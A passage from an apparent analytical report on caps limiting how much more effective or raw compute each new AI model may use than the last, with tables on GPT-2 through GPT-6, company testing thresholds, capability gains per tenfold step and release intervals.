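|---|---|---|---|---|
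| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 40–300× | 7.5× | 1–2× | 2× |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 25–130× | 5× | 5–25× | 5× |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 7–23× | 3× | 2–8× | 4× |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 1–5× | 5× | 3–260× | 90× |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 | 5–14× | 3× | 1.6–12× | 8× |

Publishing OpenAI's FLOP counts would remove most of the uncertainty about GPT-3 but very little of the uncertainty about GPT-5. GPT-6 is in between. If its reinforcement learning used twice as much compute as pre-training, its raw compute step could be as high as 41×, and the FLOP counts would remove about half of the uncertainty.

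### How many models each cap would have required

If each new model may have at most k times the compute of the one before, then growth by a factor of S takes

number of models = log S / log k, rounded up

counting the final model. For the spreadsheet's 948× step to GPT-4 and a cap of 10×, that is 2.98 / 1, or three models. Under a cap of 4× it is 2.98 / 0.60 = 4.9, or five.

| Step | Size | Cap of 10× | Cap of 4× | Cap of 2× |
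|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3, effective (spreadsheet) | 325× | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3, raw | 75× | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4, effective (spreadsheet) | 948× | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4, raw | 70× | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5, effective (central) | 100× | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5, raw | 2.5× | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6, effective (central) | 50× | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6, raw (midpoint) | 8× | 1 | 2 | 3 |

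The counts depend on the logarithm of S, so errors in S change them fairly little, at least under the looser caps. Across the GPT-4 range of 250× to 2,400×, almost a factor of ten, the count rises from three models to four under a 10× cap, from four to six under a 4× cap, and from eight to twelve under a 2× cap.

OpenAI came closer to a 10× cap than the full step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 suggests, because it trained GPT-3.5 in between. It took two steps where the cap would have required three. The steps were uneven, and the first, from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, was probably 27× to 80×.

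Training intermediate models also takes compute. If OpenAI had split the 70× rise in raw compute evenly across three models and trained each from scratch, the two intermediate ones would have added about 30% to the compute of the final run. With five models, the extra would have been about 70%. With ten, it would have been about 185%, so nearly two-thirds of all the training compute would have gone into models that existed mainly to satisfy the cap. A developer could recover some of the expense by selling the intermediate models, but a 2× cap would still be much more expensive than a 10× one.

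### The 4× and 2× thresholds in company policies

AI companies have used multiples of effective compute in their own safety policies, and these are the obvious reference points for a cap. Anthropic (2023) promised in the first version of its scaling policy to test for dangerous capabilities after every 4× increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Three months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) required tests after every 2× increase and after any "major algorithmic breakthrough".

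Anthropic chose to test at every 4× increase in effective compute to leave a safety margin. Models come in discrete sizes and good tests take time, so a developer can accidentally pass a danger level. Anthropic therefore aimed to design tests that trigger about 6× in effective compute before that level. A model that almost triggers one test can then grow 4× before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the danger level while the company evaluates it. Anthropic thought that more dangerous models might need tests every 2×.

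These multiples determine when a developer has to test. Under either policy, a developer could have raised effective compute 800× in one training run if it tested along the way and found nothing alarming. If a test failed, Anthropic's policy called for pausing training until the company had the right safeguards.

The timetable can also be less demanding than it sounds. In a 95-day run at a steady pace, like the one reported for GPT-4, a model reaches a sixteenth of its final compute after six days and a quarter after 24. Pausing to test at those two points would cover the last 16× of growth. If a cap counted partly trained versions as models, a developer could comply with a 4× limit this way, and the cap would become a testing timetable too. Anthropic warned that a model tested partway through can look weaker than it is because it hasn't yet had some of its fine-tuning.

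Neither company has kept its original rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May of that year, still had the 4× trigger, but Anthropic replaced that system in February 2026. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no compute trigger. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with an extra analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model the company plans to release, and the passage on timing quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) gives no multiple.

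| Policy | When the company tests or reports |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every 4× in effective compute, and every three months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Every increase of more than 2× in effective compute |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Every 4× in effective compute, or after six months of better fine-tuning and tools |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Each planned frontier release, and unexpectedly large gains in capability |
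| Naver, a South Korean company | Every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Every three to six months, and after significantly more capable releases |

When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it dropped the 6× buffer because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. It kept a separate time-based threshold for fine-tuning and tools, explaining that it had no metric for converting those gains into effective compute. The same problem makes the step to GPT-5 so uncertain.

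Neither company promised in these documents to keep the step between two models below a fixed size. A footnote in Anthropic's 2025 policy comes closest. If a model falls just short of a dangerous threshold, an executive may limit further training to "some amount less than the default 4x" until stronger safeguards are in place. Such a cap would have been temporary and discretionary, and would have applied only to Anthropic's own models.

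### What a tenfold step buys

A cap is easier to judge if we know how much capability a tenfold increase in effective compute (one OOM) adds. Redwood Research estimates that it adds about one standard deviation of human ability, "with big error bars". On a bell curve, that is the distance from the median to about the 84th percentile.

The estimate comes mainly from comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. Redwood Research converted both models' percentiles on exams for human students into standard deviations and subtracted. GPT-4 was better by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.0 on the quantitative GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT, 1.4 on the verbal GRE and 1.9 on AP calculus, an average of 1.2. The step between the two models was 1 to 1.5 OOMs, so the average gain was 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations per OOM. Individual exams range from 0.3 to 1.9 per OOM.

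| Effective step | OOMs | Gain at 1 standard deviation per OOM | Range across the exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1–0.6 |
| 4× | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2–1.1 |
| 10× | 1 | 1 | 0.3–1.9 |
| 100× | 2 | 2 | 0.7–3.8 |
| 800× | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.0–5.5 |

OpenAI's reasoning models fit the central figure. Redwood Research finds that o1-preview, o1 and o3 were each about one standard deviation better than the last on competitive programming and on the AIME mathematics competition, and OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. Two other comparisons give much higher figures. The record of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, suggests 2 to 4 standard deviations per OOM, and a rough analogy with human brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6. The post gives these less weight than the record of language models, but they raise its best guess a little. If the higher figures are right, even a 10×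 cap allows very large jumps.

The same step in standard deviations also means something different near the top of a field. In Redwood Research's example of a profession of 2 million people, moving from the median to one standard deviation above it takes someone from rank 1,000,000 to about 300,000, while moving from three standard deviations to four takes them from rank 2,700 to 63. A 10× step from a mediocre model gives a better assistant, but the same step from an excellent model gives one whose work almost nobody in the profession can match or check.

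### Whether past steps justify a loose cap

The argument for a loose cap is that OpenAI took a step of about 100× and then one of about 800×, and neither caused a catastrophe. The steps to GPT-5 and GPT-6 were probably smaller. A cap at 800× would keep developers within the range of past steps. It would hardly burden them, but it would also have almost no effect. At 80,000 Hours' estimate of 12× a year, effective compute takes 2.7 years to grow 800×, so the cap would affect only a developer that went that long without a new model.

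We can learn little about safety from this record, though, because the models were weak. In 2023 Anthropic classed a typical language model from 2018 as obviously incapable of causing a catastrophe. It placed Claude 2, and probably the other leading models of the time, one level up, where a model might give some information about biological weapons but too unreliably to be useful. An 800× step that ends at that level would be harmless whether or not large steps are dangerous in general, so the lack of harm is little evidence that large steps are safe.

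The danger of a step depends on where it ends, and steps today start from more capable models. Anthropic now commits to keeping up protections designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The historical steps are far too large for the old 6× buffer. If tests give a developer 6× of warning, a 100× step ends 17× past the level the tests were meant to protect, and an 800× step ends more than 130× past it.

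This suggests basing the size of a cap on how much warning tests give. If a developer can show that its tests give 6× of warning in effective compute, a cap of 4× is reasonable and a cap of 10× isn't. Nobody has shown this, which is why Anthropic gave up the figure. The best argument for 4× therefore rests on what testing ought to achieve, and the number itself was a judgement.

One argument against a very tight limit is that, if it grew more slowly than hardware, it would recreate the overhang of unused hardware that made GPT-3's jump possible. A commenter on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a 2023 proposal to limit yearly growth, warned that someone could then rush ahead and build something much better than the best existing models.

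Past steps may also be a poor guide if AI systems take over most AI research. In a post it describes as speculative, Redwood Research gives a median guess that better software would add 6 OOMs of effective compute in the first year after that happens. That would be six successive models at 10× steps, ten at 4× or twenty at 2×, and a cap on raw compute wouldn't restrict any of them.

### Which caps would have bound GPT-5 and GPT-6

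A cap needs a baseline, and for the two latest whole-number releases the choice of baseline decides nearly everything:

| New model | Baseline | Raw step | Effective step | Raw caps it breaks | Effective caps it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4 | 2.5× | 7–650× | 2× | 2× and 4×, probably 10× |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4.5 | 0.2× | 1–3× | None | Possibly 2× |
| GPT-6 | GPT-5 | 5–14× | 7–165× | 2× and 4×, possibly 10× | 2× and 4×, probably 10× |
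| GPT-6 | GPT-5.5 | 0.6–1.8× | 1–4× | None | Possibly 2× |

The second row assumes that GPT-5 had between 6% and 17% of GPT-4.5's pre-training compute, depending on how much of GPT-5's total compute went to reinforcement learning. Multiplying by roughly 10× for reasoning training and about 1.9× for eight months of progress at the usual rate gives an effective step of 1.2× to 3.2×. The last row is less certain because it uses an illustrative 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-5.5, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

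A 10× cap on effective compute between whole-number generations would probably have blocked both GPT-5 and GPT-6, while the same cap between consecutive large models would have blocked neither. Developers could easily avoid a cap on generations by renaming models, since they choose the version numbers. A cap on consecutive models is harder to avoid that way, but on these numbers a 10× limit would rarely bind. Even a 4× limit would have been close to the steps OpenAI has recently taken.

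A cap could also use the best model from any company as its baseline, instead of the developer's own last model. If the baseline is the developer's own last model, a company that starts 10× behind can't catch up in one step, so smaller companies would have reason to object. One critic of the 0.2 OOMs proposal similarly complained that anyone without a model like GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status for years.

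Raw caps look weakest against GPT-5. A 4× raw cap would have allowed it even with GPT-4 as the baseline, although its gain in capabilities was about as large as GPT-4's. Epoch AI and its co-authors expect more cases like this. They warn that if reasoning training keeps giving such high returns, a model could use a fraction of the compute in existing legal thresholds and still be far more capable than the models those thresholds were meant to catch. They still see advantages in raw compute, because a developer decides roughly how much to use before training starts, and an auditor can check it afterwards and compare it between companies.

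A cap on effective compute would catch GPT-5, but the developer would have to know the size of the model's step before it could comply. The method for measuring it in Anthropic's 2025 policy requires a fitted scaling trend, a choice of relevant tasks and a way of weighting them. Anthropic called the method "an open research question". The result depends heavily on which tasks are chosen, as GPT-6 Astra's uneven gains on ordinary benchmarks showed.

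Measurement error also limits how small a cap can usefully be. Even when developers' figures meet the European accuracy rules, the ratio between two models can be off by a factor of 1.9. That error is almost as large as a 2× cap on raw compute, and effective compute is harder to measure. A 10× cap on effective compute is about the smallest that outsiders could hope to check, and even that is optimistic for a model like GPT-5.

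### The time between models

A cap on the step between models says nothing about how often models may come. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 in September. With steps that frequent, a developer can stay under a small cap and still grow quickly. The fastest growth that a cap of k allows, if a developer may start from a new baseline every T months, is k^(12/T) a year:

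| Cap | New model every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 16× a year | 4× | 2× |
| 4× | 256× | 16× | 4× |
| 10× | 10,000× | 100× | 10× |

80,000 Hours estimates that effective compute has grown roughly 12× a year, and Redwood Research estimates about 15×. A 10× cap with one model a year would slow growth only slightly, and a 4× cap with a model every six months wouldn't slow it at all. Of the combinations in the table, only 2× every six months, 4× a year and 2× a year would cut the current pace substantially. Without a minimum interval, even a 2× cap permits the current trend if the developer produces a new model about every three months.

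The cap limits how far a model can go past what people have tested, and the interval gives them time to act on what they find. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and decide what to do within about a month of a model reaching the 4× trigger. If that month were the only delay, a 4× cap would allow about 17-million-fold growth in a year, so in practice the hardware and the pace of research would set the limit.

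*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* would limit growth in the largest training runs, adjusted for better algorithms, to 58% a year from 2020 to 2050. By the paper's calculation, this would have delayed a model of GPT-4's size until March 2029. Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets a far higher warning level, a doubling of the normal rate of progress, which it treats as a sign that AI may be dramatically accelerating AI research. In its worked example, effective compute grows 81× a year instead of 9×.

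On the central estimates, effective compute grew about 11× a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 37× a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6. The second rate is well above Anthropic's illustrative normal rate, but much of the growth came from OpenAI's return to large training runs after a small one. A yearly limit would have to average over several models to avoid treating such catch-up as an acceleration. Anthropic does something similar when it compares current progress with the fastest rate sustained over at least three model generations.
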